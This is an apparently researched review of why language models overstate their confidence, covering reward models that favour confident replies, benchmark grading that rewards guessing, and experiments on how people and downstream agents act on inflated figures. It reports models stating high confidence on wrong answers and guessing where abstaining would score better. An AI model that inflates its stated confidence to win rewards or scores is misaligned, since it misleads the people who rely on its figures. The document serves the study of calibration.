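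Post-training made written percentages worse, raising the average ECE from an already poor 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat template. These figures are high partly because three-quarters of the options were wrong. A model that stated 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a small set of internal components that raise the model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Intervening on only ten of them improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency, but its experiments covered only post-trained models, so they don't show whether the base models already had it.

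### Reward models that prefer high confidence

RLHF could raise stated confidence if the reward model scores confident responses higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence score to each response. For example, one reply about how to clean a car ended with "Confidence: 2."

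In one comparison, reward models scored two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). They consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the response was one of the rejected ones. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than before. The preference for high confidence was weaker, but still present, without the instruction to rate confidence.

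This bias could make a model overconfident in the following way:

1. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses, which rarely include confidence scores. Nothing in the data teaches it that a wrong answer should come with a low score.
2. During RLHF, the model being trained gives the same wrong answer twice, once with a confidence of 9 and once with a 3.
3. The reward model gives the first response a higher reward, so the update makes high scores more likely.

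Leng and colleagues also compared publicly available models before and after preference training. The models' confidence scores varied more before the training and were mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

Their own training runs give more mixed support. They trained Llama3-8B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score. The table gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence when it answered without showing its reasoning. The last two columns show results for the proposed fixes.

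| Questions | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Science exams | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional exams | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

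Leng and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as harmful to calibration, but it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of the two models they trained on four of the six question sets. For the other model, Mistral-7B, it raised the ECE on five of the six, by less than two percentage points each time.

The ECE can fall while confidence rises, if accuracy rises faster. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On the questions about common misconceptions, this gives an average confidence of about 87% before RLHF, 89% after ordinary RLHF and 99% after RLHF with confidence requests. The bias in the reward model seems to have a strong effect when the training prompts ask for confidence scores and a weak one when they don't. It doesn't explain why average confidence was already about 87% before RLHF, when the model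 answered only 41% of those questions correctly.

The first fix, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. The researchers attached both a high and a low confidence score to each chosen and rejected response, then trained the reward model to prefer the high score on chosen responses and the low score on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward for the rest, and compares that reward with a running average of recent rewards:

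adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If a response earns 1 point more than the average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points and a stated confidence of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. If it earns 1 point less than the average, the signs reverse.

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced the ECE on all six sets of questions compared with ordinary RLHF, and neither needed answer keys. But they did little to improve discrimination. On the common-sense questions, the AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary RLHF, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. The PPO-C formula is also not a proper scoring rule. Its adjustment is linear in confidence, so the best confidence to state is always 1 for a response expected to beat the average and 0 for one expected to fall below it.

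### Annotators' dislike of hedging

Reward models learn from human choices, so their bias may come partly from the people who made those choices. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases of certainty ("I'm sure it's") and hedges ("I think it's") in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and phrases of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. So the annotators did not favour certainty, but in direct comparisons they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

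These differences are small, and the comparison does not control for answer quality. Annotators may have rejected some hedged texts because their answers were worse.

The reward model trained on this data showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to a question about a country's capital, varying the opening phrase of the reply. On average, it gave plain statements 4.03, replies that opened with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and replies that opened with a hedge −1.86. A model trained to maximize these scores would mainly learn to leave out hedges.

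The researchers also compared successive versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the RLHF version used more phrases of certainty than hedges. This suggests that RLHF changed the wording. It also counts against imitation of human text as an explanation for confident wording, because the base model, which is the closest to ordinary human text, hedged more often than it expressed certainty.

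Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but missing hedges are still common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, while only 2.1% used assertive language. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% vs. 40%), but models hedged too rarely for hedges to be a good guide to which answers were wrong (AUROC 0.56).

A dislike of hedges explains why a model leaves out "I'm not sure", but that alone doesn't explain why it writes 95% when asked for a number.

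### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a question with the same answer placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

Every model was more confident on average when the answer appeared to be its own. The table shows the average increase in percentage points for the six open models and for GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested separately.

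| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on school mathematics problems and on questions without answer options, though the average gaps there were mostly smaller.

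Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would be partly reasonable in ordinary use, since a model tends to give the answer it finds most likely. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The result also goes against flattery as an explanation, since flattery would predict higher confidence in the user's answers.

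For stated percentages, the two conditions differed slightly in wording as well as in the position of the answer. The prompt asked about "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the gap.

One simple correction proposed is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This improved calibration, but there were three wrong options for every right one, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so. Much of the overconfidence also remained. A model's confidence in four competing options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

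*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that models were less overconfident when the prompt asked for their confidence without asking for an answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

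"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, if it answered, so it should say that it doesn't know.

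*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. Although the prompt explained the scoring, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

The same study shows how ordinary grading can penalize a more cautious model. It had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut the share of wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the original version higher, even though it made about three times as many errors.

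This is good evidence that the incentive exists and that models answer too often. It is weaker evidence that grading caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not train models under different grading rules. They argue that the incentive affects models because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone applies the same scoring directly during training, so its measured effects are a better test of whether grading causes the behaviour.

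The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't score the stated percentage, so it gives a model no incentive to report that percentage accurately or to exaggerate it.

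## What does an overstated number cost a partner who acts on it?

An overstated number does harm when it changes what the partner does. Suppose a model gives someone an answer, which they can use at once or check first. Checking takes an hour and always catches an error. Acting on a wrong answer wastes five hours.

### When a wrong percentage changes the decision

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, using it unchecked costs 5 × (1 − *p*) on average. The person should skip the check only when *p* is above 80%, because only then is this average less than the cost of checking.

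Now suppose the model's stated confidence is 95%. A person who trusts that number expects to lose 0.25 on average by skipping the check, so they skip it. If the true chance is 60%, the average loss from skipping is actually 2, twice the loss from checking. If the true chance is 85%, the average loss from skipping is 0.75, so skipping is still the right choice and the ten-point overstatement does no harm.

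| Stated | True | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the best decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | skip | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 81% | 60% | skip | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 60% | check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 78% | skip | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 85% | skip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | check | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

How far the stated figure exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the loss, which depends on how far the true chance lies below 80%. In the last row, understatement also causes a loss, because the person makes a check that wasn't worth making.

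A partner who wants to minimize expected cost checks an answer when its probability of being correct is below 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error). If a check costs 1 and an error costs 5, that threshold is 80%. If an error costs 100, the threshold is 99%, so the partner checks an answer stated at 95% whether or not that figure is overstated. The same miscalibrated model can therefore cause losses in one job and none in another, and its expected calibration error isn't enough to predict which.

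The same losses, 5 for each uncaught error and 1 for each check, apply to the ten answers used earlier to explain calibration, six of which were right. If the model states 90% on all ten, the person checks nothing and loses 20 from the four errors. If it states 60% on all ten, the person checks everything and loses 10. If it states 99% on the right answers and 95% on the wrong ones, a person who takes the numbers literally again loses 20, while one who knows to check the answers marked 95% loses only 4.

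### The number in a Codenames clue

In Codenames, the partner acts on the number of words that a one-word clue is meant to fit, rather than on a percentage. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) gives the full rules. Two teams of two players share a board of 25 words. Nine words belong to the team that starts, eight to the other team and seven to neither, and the last one is the "assassin". Only the two clue-givers know which words are which.

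After each clue, the partner must pick at least one word and can continue after each correct pick, up to a total of one more than the clue's number. A clue number of zero removes this limit. Picking a neutral word or an opponent's word ends the turn, and an opponent's word also brings the opponents closer to winning. Picking the assassin loses the game at once. Otherwise, the first team to have all its words picked wins.

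Each further pick is usually riskier, because a sensible partner starts with the word that fits the clue best. The second and third choices fit less well, and more of the wrong words fit about as well as they do. A random guess also becomes less likely to be right, since 9 of the 25 words (36%) belong to the starting team at first, but only 6 of the remaining 22 (27%) do after three correct picks.

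Suppose that on the first turn the partner has a 95% chance of getting the first pick right, then 85% for the second and 40% for the third. Two picks find 1.76 words on average. A third adds 0.32 but raises the chance that the turn ends on a wrong word from 19% to 68%. If a wrong third pick is equally likely to land on any of the 16 words that are not the team's, the third pick has a 30% chance of giving the opponents a word and almost a 4% chance of losing the game.

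A clue-giver who says 3 when the clue fits only two words encourages a third pick with poor odds. The partner can decline that pick, but can't see the targets, and the number is the main evidence that a third target exists.

Whether such a pick is worth making depends on the scoring, just as the threshold for checking an answer depends on the costs. Stephenson and colleagues ran most of their tests on a single-team version with no opponents, where the score is the number of turns taken and a loss counts as 25 turns. If a win takes about seven turns, hitting the assassin adds 18. Suppose that finding an extra word saves half a turn and that one wrong pick in 16 hits the assassin. If *p* is the probability that the third pick is right, the pick breaks even when 0.5 × *p* = 18 × (1 − *p*) ÷ 16, so *p* is about 69%.

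Some versions change these stakes. Deshpande and colleagues trained models on Codenames without the neutral words and the assassin, so a partner who acts on too high a number can't lose the game outright. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a six-word game with three targets and three decoys. The clue comes without a number, and the partner decides how many words to pick, earning 1 point for each right pick and losing 1 for each wrong one. Another pick is worth making if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the partner has to judge that likelihood from the clue alone.

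### High numbers and lost games

The Codenames benchmark first appeared in December 2024. Stephenson and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Games* in 2025, and the revised version includes o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January of that year. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so its results are historical, but they are still useful because they include both the numbers that clue-givers stated and what their partners did next.

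The table shows the single-team results when the same model played both roles, over 100 games each. The last column shows how many words the partner found per turn, calculated by dividing the team's nine words by the average number of turns in games not lost.

| Model | Average number stated | Guesses per turn | Turns stopped early | Games lost | Turns in games not lost | Words found per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
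| o3-mini | 3.40 | 2.04 | 17.4% | 19% | 6.11 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.95 | 1.97 | 16.0% | 25% | 6.65 | 1.35 |
| o1-mini | 2.09 | 1.91 | 11.6% | 24% | 6.71 | 1.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.02 | 1.84 | 6.9% | 22% | 7.06 | 1.27 |
| o1-preview | 1.95 | 1.88 | 11.0% | 13% | 5.93 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 14.7% | 16% | 7.85 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.63 | 1.46 | 3.9% | 14% | 8.00 | 1.13 |
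| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.0% | 16% | 7.83 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.1% | 8% | 8.89 | 1.01 |

o3-mini stated more than twice as high a number as GPT-4o on average, and lost three more games out of 100. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. When o3-mini's team didn't lose, it finished almost two turns sooner. Even with each loss counted as 25 turns, its average score was better, at 9.70 against 10.58.

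The gap between o3-mini's stated number and its partner's guesses, 3.40 against 2.04, can reflect more than overconfidence, because a turn falls short when the partner either picks a wrong word or chooses to stop. The partner stopped early on 17.4% of turns. To explain the whole gap, each of those turns would have had to leave almost eight words unguessed, which is close to impossible with only nine words to find. Wrong picks therefore probably account for most of the gap. o3-mini's partner picked 3.4 neutral or opposing words per game of about six turns, while GPT-4o's partner picked 2.2 per game of about eight turns.

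A wrong pick can result from a bad clue as well as an overstated number. In one game, GPT-4o gave the clue "picnic" with the number 2 when its team still needed "plate", "trunk" and "beach". The partner found "plate" and then wrongly picked "jam". The clue fit only one target well, so a 1 would have been more accurate. In another game, where the assassin was "bolt", Llama 3.1 gave the clue "spark" with the number 2, but "spark" would have been dangerous with any number.

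The last column of the table helps distinguish bold numbers from overconfident ones. Numbers are bold if they are high, and overconfident if they exceed, on average over many turns, the number of words the partner finds. o3-mini's numbers were both, averaging 3.40 while its partner found about 1.47 words per turn. GPT-4o's numbers were low but still somewhat above what its partner found. o1-preview's numbers were little more than half as high as o3-mini's, yet its partner found slightly more words per turn and it lost fewer games. This suggests that much of o3-mini's boldness brought no benefit, although the two models may also differ in how well they choose and interpret clues.

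Stephenson and colleagues also paired different models with each other, so clue-givers can be compared with the same partner. With GPT-4o as the partner, the team lost 12% of games when Llama 3.1 gave the clues (average number 1.34), 16% when GPT-4o did (1.51), 17% when Gemini 1.5 did (1.62) and 30% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (2.04). Across all pairs of language models, the rank correlation between the average number and the share of games lost was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order.

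With the same clue-giver, the team lost less often when the partner stopped early more often. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the clues, GPT-4o stopped early on 3.7% of turns, and the team lost 30% of its games. Gemini 1.5 stopped early on 18.1% of turns, and the team lost 18%. In the games it didn't lose, the team took about half a turn longer with Gemini 1.5. Chance could just about produce a difference of 12 games in 100, but the direction is what one would expect if stopping early protects against numbers that are too high.

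### When boldness pays

The single-team scoring favours caution because one loss outweighs many slow wins. With two teams, a slow team can also lose because the other finishes first. Stephenson and colleagues ran the two-team version with four of the language models. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the highest numbers of the four, had the worst score in the single-team game but the highest average win rate in the two-team game.

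That holds only for games in which Claude's team moved first. Claude won 56.75% of those, but GPT-4o did best among teams moving second, winning 58.75%. Across both positions, excluding games between copies of the same model, GPT-4o won 56.5% of 600 games and Claude won 54.7%, so neither was clearly better. Llama 3.1, the most cautious of the four and the best in the single-team version, won 47%. Reporting high numbers was therefore no longer a handicap once speed counted, but these results don't show that it was the best policy. The researchers did not run o3-mini in this version.

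### The same number with a different partner

Older Codenames programs show how much the accuracy of a number depends on who receives it. These programs represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and treat two words as related if their vectors are close. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) describes a typical clue-giver, which looks for the clue that has the most team words closer to it than any word that isn't its team's. It gives that count as its number, and the partner picks that many of the words closest to the clue. If both programs use the same vectors, they rank the words in the same order and the partner never makes a mistake.

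Stephenson and colleagues tested one such clue-giver, built on a set of vectors called GloVe. With a partner that also used GloVe, the numbers it gave averaged 1.72, and the team made no wrong picks and lost no games. With a partner that used a different set, Word2Vec, its numbers averaged 1.74, but the team picked about 3.5 neutral or opposing words per game and lost 24% of its games.

The clue-giver's numbers went from perfectly accurate to badly overstated, although its method hadn't changed. A Codenames number is partly a forecast of how a particular partner will interpret the clue, whereas the chance that a factual answer is right doesn't depend on who reads it. Testing a model only with a copy of itself may therefore make its numbers look more reliable than they would be with other partners. The effect was much weaker among the language models, which did about as well with other models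 as with copies of themselves.

### Counting targets, guesses and words found

A second study, *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, early 2025), measured the promised number more directly. Each clue-giver listed its target words. The partner, played by the same model, saw only the clue and was asked to guess up to as many words as the clue-giver had listed. The opponent was a simple program that uncovered a fixed number of its own words each turn, usually one. Each model played 130 boards, and a game ended without a result if the model broke the format rules.

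| Model | Words targeted per turn | Words guessed | Team words found | Completed games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 50% |

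These figures show whether a partner fell short of the promised number by holding back or by guessing wrongly. On an average turn, o3-mini's partner made 0.9 fewer guesses than promised, and 0.5 of the guesses it did make found nothing for the team. DeepSeek-R1's partner made all the promised guesses, so its shortfall of 0.8 words came entirely from unsuccessful ones. It also found the most words. GPT-4o and Claude promised only slightly more words than their partners found.

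The two models that gave the largest numbers and the two that gave the smallest all won about half of their completed games, so the size of the number did not decide the result. But small numbers were too slow against a faster opponent. When the program uncovered two of its eight words per turn, it needed four turns, so a model's team had to average more than two words per turn to find its nine words first. DeepSeek-R1, the only model to average more than two, won 22% of these games, and the other models won none.

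Individual turns show that the size of a number doesn't determine whether it is overstated. On a board with obvious categories, o3-mini gave the clue "animal" for four words, "mule", "cheetah", "carp" and "guppy", and its partner found them all. On a harder board with five assassin words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "student" for two words, "pupil" and "Shakespeare". Its partner found "pupil", then picked "chair", an assassin word, and lost the game.

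On that same board, o3-mini opened with the clue "black" for all nine of its team's words, including "glove", "Shakespeare" and "wind". Its partner listed nine words, two of them assassins, which ended the game. DeepSeek-R1 also used "black" on this board, but for three words, "shadow", "pupil" and "spider", and its partner found them all. The clue was reasonable for three words but could not plausibly cover all nine. A lower number might not have saved o3-mini's team, since its partner had listed the assassin word "glass" third.

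Hakimov and colleagues included the boards with five assassins to see whether models would aim at fewer words when a mistake was more likely to lose the game. Some still aimed at many. o3-mini won 70% of its games with no assassin and 20% with five, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.5% to 10%. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 37.5%, the best result with five assassins. Each figure comes from ten boards at most, so the exact ranking means little, but every model did worse with five assassins than with none.

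Wrong picks can also lose a game gradually, by uncovering the opponent's words. On a board of abstract words, o3-mini gave clues for about three words per turn. Its partner found seven of the team's nine words but also uncovered four of the opposing program's eight, and the opponent finished first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won on the same board, mostly with clues for two words.

The largest newer set of Codenames games comes from the 2025 competition described in *MINDGAMES*, but its win rates are a poor guide to how much overstated numbers hurt a partner. Of the 879 games in the final stage, 38.6% ended because a clue-giver broke the rules, for example by using a word that was on the board. The highest-ranked small model, In2AI, played 69 games, 34 of which ended because an opponent gave an illegal clue. The organisers have released turn-by-turn records of all 6,482 Codenames games from the competition,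 so researchers could compare each clue's number with the words the partner then found.

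## Do people and other AI agents correct for overstated confidence?

The harm from overstated confidence depends partly on how much the receiver discounts it. A person who knows that a model's 95% really means about 60% can check the answer and avoid being misled. In experiments, most people who had no feedback did not notice a ten-point exaggeration. When researchers pointed it out, people became too distrustful. They learned to discount well only when they could see after each round whether the AI was right. AI agents often adopt another agent's wrong answer even when it comes without a confidence figure.

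### People who see a percentage but no results

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant chose a city, saw a simulated AI assistant's choice and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The assistant was right 70% of the time for every participant, compared with 65% for people working alone. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers, rated the assistant, and then judged 30 more photos.

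Only 26% of the people with the overconfident assistant recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. Trust did not differ significantly between this group and the group with a calibrated assistant. But people with the overconfident assistant adopted bad advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the calibrated group.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during practice. Participants read whether their assistant was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, learned after each photo whether they had been right, and saw the assistant's overall accuracy at the end. The table compares the two experiments, and its last column shows how many percentage points the assistant added to people's accuracy.

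| Assistant's average confidence | Extra help | Recognised the miscalibration | Adoption of its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | no | | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | no | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | no | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | yes | | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |
| 60% (underconfident) | yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |

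People who knew the assistant was overconfident had a lower misuse rate, 32%, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their accuracy gain was about the same as without that knowledge. They also lost trust in the assistant's answers, although these were as accurate as before. If they had known the size of the exaggeration, they could have subtracted ten points from every percentage and done as well as the calibrated group.

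The wording of the warning may have contributed to people's increased distrust. Its example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Because the warning came with feedback, the experiment can't show which of them made people more distrustful.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence expressed in words instead of percentages. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles and could revise their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time and was labeled high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labeled high and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when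 that advice was labeled high confidence.

The gap between 20 and 2 points overstates what calibration would achieve. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, and this study counted every such case as miscalibrated.

### Learning to discount from experience

People can correct for overconfidence themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) ran 50 rounds in which 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned the result after each round and earned a cent for each correct decision.

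Participants with an overconfident AI made the correct decision 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. A group with a less biased AI reached 86%. The overconfident AI's wrong answers misled people 62% of the time at first and 19% at the end.

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with a formula that converts the stated confidence *c* into the participant's own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

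ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the participant's basic trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these values, participants took a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, but only 32% at the end. For a stated 90%, their estimate rose from about 85% to 99%. Participants therefore learned to trust the AI less when it stated low confidence and more when it stated high confidence, rather than discounting every number equally.

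Adapting was unusually easy in this task because the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Real models' stated confidence separates right from wrong answers much less well, and people often learn the outcome late or never. Even in this task, 44% of participants failed to adapt when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

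Zhou and colleagues studied how people respond to phrases such as "I'm certain it's". They first tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. Answers that contained a phrase of certainty were wrong 47% of the time on average, and hedged answers 68% of the time.

In the user experiments, participants played a 50-round trivia game with an AI character called Marvin. They could rely on its answer, which earned 1 point if right and lost 1 if wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for 0 points. Each version had 25 participants. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with phrases of certainty during the first 20 rounds. After that, all its confident answers were right and all its hedged ones were wrong.

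During those 20 rounds, people relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were right, and on 73% of the confident answers that were wrong. This was a reasonable policy, because relying on a confident answer earned 0.66 − 0.34, or 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earned nothing. A participant who had correctly discounted the stated confidence to 66% should still have relied on every confident answer. At the 53% accuracy of the real models' confident answers, the average gain would have been only 0.06 points.

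The later rounds are better evidence of harm. By then Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable, but participants whose Marvin had started out overconfident made the right choice only 86% of the time. Those whose Marvin had started out underconfident recovered fully and reached 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants, but the results suggest that early overconfidence can make people misread a model after it has improved.

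### Confidence that people infer from the wording

Most chatbot answers come without a percentage or an expression of certainty. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. People evidently assumed that an answer was confident if it expressed no doubt.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

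People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

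The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's token probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer. When people changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning of uncertainty helps most when the person can act on it, such as by looking up the answer or asking an expert.

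### Wrong answers passed on without a confidence figure

An AI agent can easily compare another agent's work with its own evidence, so it may seem better protected than a person. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make this comparison in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. An upstream agent drafted an answer with its reasoning, and a downstream agent received the draft and evidence, such as relevant passages or the structure of a database. They used five sets of questions and five downstream models. The main measurement concerned the draft's content, not a stated probability.

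The researchers identified 2,667 questions that the downstream agent could usually answer correctly from the evidence alone. When they showed it the upstream agent's message, it got 297 of them (11%) wrong. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined closely, the downstream agent had adopted the upstream agent's wrong answer.

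The risk from a wrong message is higher than the 11%, because many of the messages were right. On database questions, GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong drafts from another copy of itself. It answered 17 of those questions correctly by itself, but only 6 when given the wrong draft.

Gong and colleagues tried several defences:

- Labelling the message as unverified tool output, or removing its source, made no clear difference.
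- An instruction to give priority to the evidence did not reduce the errors.
- Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In their reasoning, agents often cited the right evidence and still adopted the wrong answer.
- A general warning helped a little. Pointing out where the error was helped most, but someone would have to know that already.

Removing all messages isn't a good solution, because correct messages help. On the database questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, while removing a correct one lowered it by about 21. Removing a message therefore raises accuracy on average only if its chance of being wrong is above 21 ÷ (21 + 10.9), or about 66%. On a question set where removing wrong messages helped less, the threshold was 94%. A calibrated confidence figure could help a system decide which messages to remove, but if the figure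 were inflated, the system would keep most of the wrong messages.

Errors also become harder to catch as agents rework them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a financial reporting system from four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, without sources or confidence scores. In one of their examples, the researcher reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the growth to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

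Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the researcher's output across 140 questions. In one test, GPT-4o looked for errors without access to the true figures and detected 72% of the false ones in the researcher's text but only 51% in the final report.

Another test used a program to check the numbers. Without any checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only at the end and 16.2% when it checked after each handoff. The small difference between the first two rates is probably due to chance, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. The handoff checks also sent corrections to the next agent, so the large improvement reflects those corrections as well as the timing. However, about a third of the time the next agent removed a false figure without putting in the right one.

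The agents in this pipeline exchanged no confidence figures, so overstated confidence did not cause the errors. The two studies show how easily agents accept wrong content, which is a separate problem from how they respond to an inflated confidence figure.

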